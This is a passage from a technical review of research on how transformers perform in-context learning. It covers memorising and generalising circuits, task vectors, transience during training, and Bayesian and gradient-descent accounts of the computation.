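$$p_{\text{gen}}(b) = \frac{N_{ab}+1}{N_a+10}, \qquad p_{\text{mem}}(b) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, T_k(a,b), \qquad w_k \propto \prod_i T_k(s_{i-1},s_i)$$

The 1 and the 10 make all ten states equally likely before there is any evidence. The weight $w_k$ is the probability that the sequence comes from chain $k$.

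Suppose there are only two stored chains, and B follows A with probability 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other. A has appeared twice in the prompt, followed by B both times. Leaving other transitions aside, the chains' weights are in the ratio $0.9^2$ to $0.3^2$, or 9 to 1, so the memorising predictor gives B a probability of 0.84. The generalising predictor gives it only 3/12, or 0.25. Choosing from a short list takes much less evidence than estimating a whole table, which is why memorising lowers the training loss. On a chain outside the list, though, the memorising predictor can only blend its two stored tables, no matter how long the sequence is.

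### Matching and pooling

Gibson, Cui and Reddy traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the prediction changed. They found that the model generalises from pairs using a statistical induction head. Like the copying circuit described earlier, this head forms pairs in the first layer and matches them in the second, but it averages over all the matches, so it returns frequencies instead of a single token.

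Memorising from pairs uses a different circuit. The first layer again forms pairs, and an MLP turns each pair into a vector $\lambda$. The second attention layer then spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages these vectors, without searching for anything. A second MLP, written $\psi$ here, combines the average with the current state:

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1},s_i), \qquad \hat{p} = \psi(s_n, \varphi)$$

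The average $\varphi$ is a task vector in the same sense as in language models. When the researchers took it from a sequence from one chain and inserted it into a sequence from another, the model's predictions followed the first chain's table.

The MLP before the averaging is essential. If $\lambda$ were just the sum of one vector for the earlier state and one for the later state, the averages would reflect only how often A and B occur. They could not distinguish ABABABAB, where A is always followed by B, from AABBAABB, where it is not, because A and B each occur half the time in both. MLPs in this circuit both encode the evidence and retrieve the chain, which may be one reason to look beyond attention heads in language models.

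The two circuits that use single states are simpler. In both, the first attention layer averages over the sequence. The generalising circuit predicts directly from this average without using the current state, while the memorising circuit combines the average with the current state to look up a stored table.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy call the pooling circuit a "task recognition head", but it uses which state follows which to identify the chain, whereas task recognition in Pan and colleagues' sense ignores such pairings. A circuit can therefore find a known task without ignoring the pairings.

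### How many chains it takes

All the models first predict from the frequencies of single states. What happens next depends on K. With few chains, a model memorises, first from single states and then from pairs. With many, it jumps to generalising from pairs. With an intermediate number, it generalises for a while and then memorises, losing its ability to handle new chains while its training loss continues to fall. The disappearance of an ability during training is called transience.

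Models need about 94 or more training chains to form the matching circuit. Near that threshold, some runs formed the circuit early and others had not formed it by the end of training, even though they differed only in their random starting weights. Gibson, Cui and Reddy attribute this to a race between memorising the chains and forming the circuit. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while forming the circuit takes about the same time regardless.

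They tested this explanation by changing how fast the network learned to match and to memorise. Slowing the training of the matching circuit roughly doubled the boundary. A limit on storage alone would not explain this, because the change did not affect what the network could compute. Giving the last MLP the identity of the chain each sequence came from made memorising faster and raised the boundary tenfold.

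The matching circuit appears suddenly because its two halves are of little use separately. Attending to the previous state helps only if a later layer uses the resulting pairs of states, and that layer can't find pairs until they exist. According to the researchers' analysis, weak regularities in the data strengthen both halves. For instance, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which gives attention to the previous state a small early advantage. Once both halves are strong enough, the loss drops steeply.

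A second boundary should mark the point beyond which a model never memorises. Nobody can observe "never", so the researchers extrapolated. They measured the time between the start of generalising and the start of memorising, which grew roughly as

$$\Delta\tau \propto (K_2^* - K)^{-2}, \qquad K_2^* \approx 7{,}000$$

By this formula, generalisation would last about 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. Extrapolating the share of chains that the models had memorised gave a boundary of about 5,000. The likely cause is limited capacity. Each table has 90 independent probabilities, so to memorise 7,000 chains the network has to store 630,000 numbers and retrieve them through a hidden state of only 64 dimensions.

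### One circuit with two functions

Gibson, Cui and Reddy also found that pooling can support generalising as well as memorising, although the results so far have linked generalising with matching. They built a minimal network that could only encode pairs, average them and decode the result, so it could not form an induction head. With enough chains, and a task vector of at least about 100 numbers, it generalised almost perfectly. A ten-by-ten transition table has 100 entries, so a vector of that size could encode the transitions themselves instead of identifying a stored chain.

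With few training chains, the same network memorised even when the vector was large enough to hold the whole table. A full transformer gave similar results when the researchers forced its second attention layer to spread its attention evenly.

Finding a task vector in a language model therefore doesn't show that the model is retrieving a known task, because the vector may describe a new one. In these small networks, one vector can hold a new mapping if it is large enough and training was varied enough. The transplants of antonyms and capitals could not settle whether this was possible.

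### Familiar and new tasks in separate directions

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) shows that one model can retrieve some tasks and generalise to others. The transformers predicted rolls of biased dice, regression outputs or Markov chains. Three main tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the remaining 10%.

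For each main task $k$, they defined the task vector $\theta_k$ as the average hidden state after a long sequence from that task, minus the average over all tasks. In the middle layers, the hidden state at position $t$ of a familiar sequence was close to

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}, \qquad \beta_{t,k}\ge 0, \quad \sum_k \beta_{t,k}=1$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average at that position and $\nu_{s_t}$ represents the current token. With three tasks, the weights $\beta$ describe a point in a triangle. The point starts near the middle and moves to a corner as evidence accumulates, and the weights closely track the correct probability of each task.

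The weights also control the output. When Yan and colleagues set them to arbitrary values in the Markov model, its predictions moved towards the corresponding blend of chains. The KL divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ, fell from 0.23 to 0.06. It was between 0.14 and 0.20 when they swapped or relabelled the corners of the triangle, so the effect depends on the individual task vectors as well as the plane they lie in.

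The probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five independent ways, but three task vectors span only a plane. A model that handles every possible die therefore has to use directions outside that plane. These directions don't have to be perpendicular to the plane, but they nearly were when training included many minor tasks. This is less surprising than it sounds, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. Yan and colleagues therefore also tested whether the model depends on these directions.

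They deleted either the task-vector plane or a small set of directions outside it. The table gives the resulting increase in loss as a percentage of the reduction the prompt normally provides. At 100% the benefit of the prompt is gone, and above that the model does worse than it would with no prompt.

| Data | Plane deleted: main tasks | Plane deleted: new tasks | Other directions deleted: main tasks | Other directions deleted: new tasks |
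|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Deleting random directions outside the plane reduced performance on new tasks by no more than 3%. This is the kind of double dissociation that Kim's experiment lacked, with the same measure in all four cells. The selection somewhat favours this result, because Yan and colleagues chose the other directions by optimising on minor tasks and kept them out of the plane by design. But the design doesn't guarantee that the model can perform main tasks without those directions, or new tasks without the plane. The result separates directions in the hidden state, not heads or MLPs, so the same components could still write to both the plane and the other directions.

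More minor tasks made generalising more likely, as in the earlier studies. But adding minor tasks also left less training data for each, so Yan and colleagues separated the two factors. When they kept each minor task's share of the data constant, a model with 256 minor tasks still retrieved, whereas a model whose 256 minor tasks shared 10% of the data had generalised. The change also cut the main tasks' share from 90% to 60%, which may itself have affected the result. Making the hidden state 16 times wider moved the transition from about 32 minor tasks to about 390 but never removed it.

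This fits the idea of a race between circuits. A model takes longer to memorise a chain that rarely appears, so the generalising circuit can get ahead. The number of tasks seems to matter largely because it determines how often the model trains on each one.

### Where task vectors break down

The formula for $h_t$ assumes that a model can compress the prompt into a belief about the task plus the last token or last few tokens. Yan and colleagues designed tasks for which it can't. Each task was one of the 16,796 balanced strings of ten opening and ten closing brackets, with the brackets scattered among random digits. To predict the next bracket, the model has to keep track of all the earlier ones.

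At positions where a bracket had to match a distant partner, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the hidden state. The number of brackets still open left 58% to 84% of the variation unexplained. The complete string of brackets so far left only about 3%, so the model was storing the history itself. Averaging such states wouldn't give a useful representation of the task. By contrast, the formula still worked for chains in which the next state depends on up to ten earlier ones, if a window of that length replaced the current token in the formula.

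People who extract task vectors from language models usually take an average without checking for this. Averaging should work better for a task such as naming capitals than for one where the order of the whole prompt matters.

### Competing strategies with shared parts

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic report that in-context learning can emerge and then fade during training. The prompts paired images of handwritten characters with labels. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either copy the label of a matching image in the prompt or remember it. The researchers then tested the model with new labels, which it could only get from the prompt. Accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the training loss continued to improve. In-context learning was no more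 stable in deeper models. Training on more kinds of character slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined a two-layer model without MLPs. In the strategy that replaced copying, the model had memorised which label belonged to a character, but it gave the right answer only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt, regardless of which image it followed. This strategy meets Pan and colleagues' definition of task recognition, while the earlier copying strategy is a simple form of task learning. When the prompt swapped two characters' labels, the model followed the prompt early in training and used the memorised labels later.

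Both strategies use the same second layer, which finds a label and copies it. Only the first layer changes. Early in training, it attends to the previous token, so each label carries information about the image before it. Later it attends to the label itself, and the second layer matches the query with the remembered label instead. When the researchers froze the first layer partway through training, the model's behaviour stopped changing. When they gave earlier versions of the model the second layer from the end of training, the shift between strategies still happened.

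Sharing the second layer also helps copying to emerge. On data where only copying could work, a new model made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly with a second layer from a model that had ended up relying on memory. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues summarise this mixture of competition and cooperation in a small mathematical model. In simplified notation, with $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ as vectors to be learned and stars for their ideal values, the loss is

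$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\lVert a^*b^*c^* - abc\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*b^*c^* - dbc\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert ad\rVert^2$$

Each strategy is a tensor product of its parts, so it works only when all of them do. Both strategies need $b$ and $c$, which stand for the shared layer. Copying also needs $a$, while memory needs $d$, which has more entries and takes longer to learn. Training therefore completes $a$, $b$ and $c$ first. But when $\mu$ is positive, copying alone can't bring the loss to zero, so $d$ eventually grows. Because the last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, $d$ then replaces $a$.

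If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy stays. The researchers reasoned that copying was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different drawings of the same character. When they made the relevant image in the prompt identical to the query, copying persisted in both the two-layer model and a 12-layer one.

They suggest that task recognition and task learning may differ less than people had thought. Their own results limit this claim, because a one-layer model can learn the memory strategy even though it has no copying circuit to share. Recognition therefore does not require the overlap, which reflects how the two-layer model developed.

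### Transience without separate circuits

Transience may have explanations other than competition between circuits. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the phases as a trade-off between a strategy's accuracy and its complexity. It found transience in a one-layer transformer that never formed induction heads.

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) returned to linear regression, but used kernel methods instead of a transformer. These methods predict from a fixed measure of similarity between prompts and can't develop new internal features or circuits. As the amount of training data grew, they first predicted from the average training task, then generalised to new tasks, and finally began to memorise.

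The explanation lies in the order in which such learners pick up a function. They learn simple terms before complicated ones, where a term's degree is the number of quantities from the prompt that it multiplies together. If the training tasks average out to zero, the first useful term is

$$\hat{y} \approx c \sum_i y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

with a constant $c$. Every demonstration contributes its output $y_i$, weighted by how similar its input is to the query. This term has degree three, refers to no particular training task, and comes close to ridge regression. Terms of higher degree add details about the specific set of training tasks, and they pull predictions towards the stored ones. On this account, the generalising solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one.

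The theory predicts that the shape of the task set matters as well as its size. The higher terms depend on how far the training tasks depart from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Turnbull and Simon tested this on 12-layer transformers with 256 training tasks each. With ordinary random tasks, the models generalised and then memorised. When they adjusted the tasks to remove the main departures from the Gaussian shape, the model generalised throughout training. A partial adjustment delayed memorisation.

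Transience by itself is therefore weak evidence that a model contains two mechanisms. However, the theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and it describes the function a model computes, not how a transformer computes it. A model could still change circuits while the function it computes changes smoothly. Gibson, Cui and Reddy found different attention patterns before and after the switch in their Markov models.

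### How far this applies to language models

Both attention patterns occur in pretrained models, with pooling in Bakalova and colleagues' circuit and matching in Gao and Gao's. A pooled vector can be used for either retrieval or generalisation, so finding pooling in a language model doesn't show which one the model is doing.

The transience finding is harder to extend to large language models. Singh, Chan and colleagues also observed transience with inputs made from the token vectors of LLaMA models, but the prompts were still artificial and the transformer small. Ordinary text contains far more varied tasks, which should slow memorisation. The closest parallel in real pretraining is Yin and Steinhardt's finding that attention heads change roles during training, and few-shot accuracy did not collapse there.

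Yan and colleagues checked their geometry in 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They built task vectors for 12 familiar tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French, and compared these tasks with odd variants, such as repeating the input word twice or spelling the answer backwards. In each model, they used the layer where the task vectors explained the most variation in hidden states on the familiar tasks, which was always near the middle of the network. At that layer, the vectors explained 51% to 70% of the variation on the familiar tasks and, in 11 of the models, at most 12% on the odd variants.

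Movement towards a corner also occurred with the familiar tasks. In a test with five of them, the largest weight was on the right task about as often as chance after one demonstration, and at least 97% of the time after four. Similarly, when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read statements by a fictional person with one of three personalities, the weight on the right personality rose from 0.33 with no statements to about 0.95 with 128.

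Gemma-3-4B was the exception, with the vectors explaining 41% of the variation on the odd tasks. But they also explained 38% of the variation on ordinary prose that contained no task, so much of the 41% may reflect a direction common to all text in this model. Gemma also had the highest median accuracy on the familiar tasks, so a clear separation doesn't seem necessary for doing them well.

It is hard to tell from the low figures on the odd tasks whether language models have a separate mode for new tasks. The figures show that these tasks differ from the 12 that supplied the vectors, but a familiar task outside the 12, such as naming a country's currency, might also lie mostly outside the vectors' span. The odd tasks may not be new either, since backwards spelling occurs on the internet. Yan and colleagues have not yet deleted or replaced these directions in a pretrained model, so their double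 dissociation applies only to the small transformers, where the list of training tasks is complete.

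## In-context learning as Bayesian inference or as a learning algorithm

The matching and pooling circuits in Gibson, Cui and Reddy's transformers work differently, but the ideal predictors they approximate use the same kind of calculation. Each starts with a prior over possible chains, updates it on the sequence and uses the result to predict what comes next. The memorising predictor's prior includes only the stored chains, while the generalising predictor's prior makes every transition table equally likely. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that the best prediction under priors like the generalising one is a smoothed count of what has followed the current context. The earlier formula, which adds one to each count, is a special case.

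Several theories describe all in-context learning as a single computation. If they are right, recognising a task and learning one may differ only in the prior and the amount of evidence.

### The prompt as evidence about a hidden task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave the first Bayesian account, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). In their account, a pretraining document usually keeps to one pattern, which they call its concept. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model must infer the concept from the text so far. Given the prompt "Einstein was German. Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the model can infer the same concept and continue with "Polish".

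With $\theta$ for the concept, or hidden task, the prediction is

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

Suppose a model assigns a prior probability of 0.9 to ordinary sentiment labels and 0.1 to reversed ones, and assigns each label an 80% chance of being correct for its task. The odds in favour of the ordinary task start at 9. The label "positive" on a complaint has a probability of 0.2 under the ordinary task and 0.8 under the reversed one, so it divides the odds by four. One such demonstration lowers the odds to 2.25, and a second lowers them to 0.56, which makes the reversed task more probable.

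With "foo" and "bar", neither mapping has a head start, so the odds start at 1. The same rule then gives the following probabilities for the label that fits the demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Ordinary labels | Reversed labels | "foo" and "bar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 26% | 50% |
| 1 | 78% | 38% | 68% |
| 2 | 80% | 58% | 76% |
| 4 | 80% | 78% | 80% |

As in the one-process formula from the prompt experiments, a single rule produces both the nearly flat scores that look like recognition and the rising scores that look like learning. In the Bayesian version, the model also never learns a mapping that had zero prior probability.

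Prompts contain transitions that are rare in ordinary documents, such as a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which few biographies make. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions still become optimal as demonstrations accumulate, provided that the right concept differs enough from the others to outweigh the effect of these transitions. The proof assumes that hidden Markov models generated the pretraining documents and that the right concept was among those in pretraining. It therefore covers selecting a known task, even one whose labels look unfamiliar, but not learning a new one.

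They also trained networks on artificial documents with this structure. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention heads, learned from demonstrations. The theory describes a calculation that a network could perform without induction heads.

### Retrieval and learning in one posterior

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, extend the idea to tasks that lie near familiar ones without matching them. In their model, each task is a linear function, and the pretraining tasks form groups that cluster around centres $w_m$. Bayes' rule then changes two things: how probable each group is, and where its centre lies. When the input is a single number, the new centre and the prediction for a query $x$ are

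$$\tilde{w}_m = \frac{w_m + \delta \sum_i x_i y_i}{1 + \delta \sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad \hat{y} = x \sum_m \tilde{\pi}_m \tilde{w}_m$$

Here $\tilde{\pi}_m$ is the updated probability of group $m$, and $\delta$ is the variance of the tasks within a group divided by the variance of the output noise. A small $\delta$ therefore means that the groups are tight and their centres move slowly.

Take two equally likely groups centred on slopes of 1 and −1, and demonstrations that all pair the input 1 with the output 0.4. With a task variance of 0.05 and a noise variance of 1, the model's beliefs develop as follows:

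| Demonstrations | Probability of the positive group | Centre of the positive group | Predicted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 20 | over 99% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 100 | over 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After four demonstrations, the model has nearly settled on a group, but the centre of that group has barely moved. Lin and Lee call this stage task retrieval. With more demonstrations, the centre moves towards 0.4, which they call task learning. The same formula produces both changes, so there is no switch between the two stages.

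The prediction also gets worse before it gets better as demonstrations are added. One demonstration is too few to single out a familiar group, and the model's estimate happens to fall near 0.4. With four, the model settles on the nearest familiar group. Lin and Lee use this effect to explain why a few demonstrations sometimes reduce accuracy. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word, GPT-3 scored 76.2% without demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with more.

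They found a similar pattern when they gave GPT-4 addition problems whose answers followed a biased rule. The model gave the ordinary sum in 25% of cases with no demonstrations and in 66% with two. With 16, it gave the ordinary sum in 15% of cases and the biased one in 83%. The first demonstrations helped it retrieve ordinary addition even though their answers were wrong, and it learned the biased rule only after seeing more of them.

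The theory also predicts that random labels eventually hurt performance, even though Min and colleagues saw little harm. Lin and Lee tried more than 32 demonstrations on models with longer context windows, and error rates began to rise. This result fits their theory, but it would also fit any other account in which evidence from labels accumulates.

### Choosing a strategy during pretraining

Lin and Lee assume that pretraining has produced the ideal predictor for its data. Small transformers often depart from that ideal, since many learn to generalise even when memorising would lower their training loss. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues explain this with a second level of Bayesian inference during training.

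They treat the trained network as a blend of a memorising predictor $M$ and a generalising predictor $G$:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\eta)\, M + \big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\, G, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \Delta C$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the log odds $\eta$ into a probability, and $N$ is the number of training steps. $\Delta L$ is how much memorising lowers the average loss, and $\Delta C$ is how much complexity it adds. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity from the compressed size of each predictor's code and data. A memorising predictor must store every training task, so $\Delta C$ grows with the number of tasks.

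Early in training $N$ is small, complexity dominates and the network generalises. As training continues, the advantage in loss builds up until memorising takes over, which explains transience. The takeover occurs when $\eta$ is zero:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\, \Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

To test the formula, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and a third constant, which rescales complexity, to the predictions of small transformers. The formula explained on average 97% of the variance in linear regression. It agreed with the transformers 92% of the time in a classification task, and the rank correlation was 0.97 in a task about drawing balls from urns. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over would grow faster than the number of tasks. At high task diversity, it predicted a slow drift towards memorising, which they observed. Raventós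 and colleagues had reported movement only towards generalising in this range.

Part of this success comes from choosing the two predictors in advance. The transformers mostly behave like one or the other, so the formula mainly has to predict where the transition between them occurs. It does this well. The estimated probability of memorising correlated at 0.98 or more with how close the transformers were to the memorising predictor.

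The blend and Lin and Lee's theory make different predictions about new tasks, which researchers could test. Training fixes the blend's weights, so no prompt can change them, and a network that has come to rely on memorising should fail on a new task however many demonstrations it is given. In Lin and Lee's model, the network always learns the new task if it is given enough demonstrations. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only to sequences from training tasks, where the two predictions barely differ. Yan and colleagues' transformers handled both main and new tasks, which suggests that the prompt can determine which strategy some networks use.

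### Belief updating in language models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply a similar formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their prompts showed up to 128 yes-or-no answers that fit a personality such as narcissism, and the model had to answer further questions in the same way. They also steered the model by adding $m$ times a fixed direction to its hidden state. The log odds that it adopts the personality are

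$$\log \text{odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is now the number of demonstrations. They interpret $b$ as the model's prior belief, the last term as evidence from the prompt, and steering as a change to the prior.

For illustration, let $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The model then switches after 36 demonstrations, since $\sqrt{36} = 6$. Steering that adds 3 to the log odds reduces this number to 9. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour across five personalities. Results were similar when Bigelow and colleagues permuted the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for sentences about finance.

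The formula is a substantive claim, because steering and demonstrations could have interacted instead of adding up. But its exponent doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, under which independent demonstrations should each contribute the same amount of evidence, as they do in the sentiment example. Here each new demonstration counts for less. Bigelow and colleagues adopt this discount because earlier researchers had observed it. The discount helps describe Kossen and colleagues' finding that certainty about flipped labels levels off, although under the formula certainty would keep growing slowly. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual answers, and it doesn't specify how the network updates.

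If a model infers a hidden task, some part of its activations should represent the result. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this representation in Llama-3-8B, using prompts about several kinds of factual relation. They corrupted the prompts and then restored 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. This recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. Replacing the values in these 68 to 73 dimensions with those from a prompt about another relation changed the answers to fit that relation. The model therefore has a compact representation of the task, but the experiment doesn't show that the model infers the task by Bayes' rule.

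### Tests of the Bayesian account

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of Bayes' rule that holds whatever the prior. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a biased coin and gives heads a probability of 0.3. If it now generates imaginary tosses and adds them to its prompt, its prediction may wander in any one run, but the average over many runs must stay at 0.3, because imaginary tosses carry no new information. This is the martingale property:

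$$p(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \ldots, z_n) = p(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \ldots, z_n) \quad \text{for every } k$$

Most of the models Falck and colleagues tested passed on coin tosses when generating half as many values as they had seen. GPT-4 was the main exception. More models failed when generating twice as many values as they had seen. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a test about symptoms and diseases. The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with new data than it should. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

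A model can drift over a long series of its own outputs for reasons that have little to do with how it uses demonstrations. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the prompt with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the shift. Kim and colleagues point out that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

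Even a full pass would not show that a model is inferring anything, because a copier that always repeats one of its earlier answers at random also satisfies the property exactly. If 30% of those answers are "A", it says "A" with probability 0.3, and its expected share of "A" afterwards is still 30%.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate the exact rule and ask how much the violations cost. Bayesian predictions about independent examples don't depend on their order, but a transformer's do. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction for ordering $g$, and $\bar{q}$ its average over orderings. The cost then splits into two parts:

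$$\mathbb{E}_g\, \text{KL}(b \,\Vert\, q_g) = \text{KL}(b \,\Vert\, \bar{q}) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

Here the KL divergence is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the Bayesian ones, and $J$ is the part due to order alone. After 256 random zeros and ones, the total extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 for one with 14 billion, compared with a loss of one bit for predicting a fair coin flip. The researchers mixed 1% of uniform guessing into the model's probabilities to avoid extreme values.

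After 256 observations, almost any sensible predictor will be close to the Bayesian one, so short sequences are more informative. On short sequences, Chlon and colleagues compared the models with a rule that sets each symbol's probability to its observed frequency, which gives unseen symbols a probability of zero. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to this rule's, and the difference was largest when the models had seen the fewest symbols. Language models therefore come close to Bayesian predictions on simple random sequences, but they don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Neither result shows how they handle a prompt about film reviews, for which nobody knows the right prior.

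### Regression and gradient descent in the forward pass

A rival theory describes in-context learning as an ordinary learning algorithm that runs in the forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces a prediction. On this view, the layers fit a small temporary model, held in the network's activations, to the demonstrations. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) and *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald and colleagues, 2023) explored this idea. According to Lin and Lee, this research shows that an attention layer with suitable weights performs gradient descent exactly, and finds similarities between gradient descent and what transformers do with a prompt.

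Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a linear model that starts at zero, with squared error and step size $s$, one step gives

$$w_1 = s\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \hat{y} = w_1 \cdot x = s \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

An attention head without softmax can compute the right-hand side, using the demonstrations' inputs as keys, their outputs as values and the new input as the query. Additional layers can take more steps. But the same expression is the first useful term in Turnbull and Simon's theory of kernel methods, and the learners that theory describes take no such steps on the prompt. A matching prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a particular algorithm.

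The rival accounts can even agree exactly. Ridge regression fits the demonstrations while penalising large weights. A Bayesian who believes that large weights are improbable arrives at the same estimate. If the inputs form the rows of a matrix $Z$, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior on each weight is a standard bell curve, then both give

$$\hat{\beta} = (Z^\top Z + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} Z^\top y$$

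Tang and colleagues use this standard result in their analysis, and they note that it doesn't show how a transformer does the computation.

Changing the inputs can distinguish between versions of the algorithm. Suppose we double every input, including the query, but keep the linear function the same. The outputs and the correct answer then double too. In the one-step formula, $y_i$, $x_i$ and $x$ each double, which multiplies the prediction by eight, so a prediction that was right before is now four times too large. Least squares, which solves for the weights fully, would still be right. A transformer that had learned only one step, tuned to its training inputs, would have learned something much narrower than regression.

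Several results already described count against a general algorithm of this kind in real networks:

- Regression on the demonstrations would treat old and new tasks alike, but Raventós and colleagues' transformers failed on new tasks after training on only a few.
- A gradient step on all demonstrations together adds them up, so their order can't matter. Kossen and colleagues found that language models give more weight to labels near the query.
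- Random labels leave nothing to fit. A learner that starts from zero would have to guess, while language models often keep much of their accuracy.

In de Wynter's experiments, accuracy also fell as the test inputs became less similar to the demonstrations. This is weaker evidence, because many ordinary learning algorithms have the same problem.

The learning-algorithm theory would explain the results with random labels if the temporary model started from values learned in pretraining instead of zero. But if the algorithm also stayed close to those values unless the demonstrations provided evidence for changing them, the values would act as a prior, and the theory would be hard to distinguish from the Bayesian one.

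### What a shared formula explains

The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian rules out little unless the prior is specified. Falck and colleagues cite the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that, under mild conditions, any predictor that ignores the order of its data is equivalent to Bayesian inference with some prior. Without a stated prior, the claim is therefore largely that order doesn't matter, which is false for language models.

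Both theories can also easily explain results that neither predicted, such as the failure of Gao and Gao's models on odd and even numbers. A Bayesian can reasonably say that the models gave this rule almost no prior probability, and a supporter of regression can reasonably say that the models lacked the feature they needed for the regression.

More specific versions of the Bayesian account are easier to prove wrong. Lin and Lee's theory predicted that biased sums could make GPT-4 better at ordinary addition, and Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicted that steering would not change how much each demonstration counts. Both predictions held, which supports the idea that one rule can govern behaviour both when a model follows its prior and when the prompt overrides it.

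These accounts reveal much less about how a network computes its predictions. Matching and pooling circuits can both produce the generalising prediction for Markov chains, and a network without attention can also learn from demonstrations. Separate parts of a network may also compute different terms of a single formula. When Gao and Gao removed heads outside their circuit, the influence of word meaning rose sharply and that of the demonstrations hardly changed. In Bayesian terms, they changed the prior and left the evidence almost unchanged. Even a full double dissociation, in which the prior and the evidence could each be changed without affecting the other, would be compatible with a single inference, because Bayes' rule combines the two.

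## Whether the proposed divisions coincide

If researchers who altered prompts, removed heads and trained small networks had all found the same division, it would be strong evidence that in-context learning has two parts, since no single method could be responsible. The five main proposals look alike, because most of them contrast something general with something specific to the prompt. But they divide different kinds of things:

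| Division | What it divides | How researchers found it | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition and learning (Pan and colleagues) | Conditions: what the labels allow a model to use | Random and abstract labels | GPT-3, OPT and LLaMA, 350 million to 175 billion parameters |
| Retrieval and generalisation (Gibson, Cui and Reddy) | Computations: predicting from stored tasks or from the prompt alone | Ideal predictors and traced circuits | Two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains |
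| Induction heads and function-vector heads (Yin and Steinhardt) | Components | Scores for each head, then ablation | 12 models, 70 million to 7 billion |
| Token-level and word-level copying (Feucht and colleagues) | Components | Patching scores, then ablation | Four models, about 7 to 8 billion |
| Schema and binding (Kim) | Information: the type of task and a particular pair | Activations moved between prompts | Nine models, 370 million to 13 billion |

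The circuits for sentiment labels and three-word patterns add a division into stages, such as marking the labels and then reading them.

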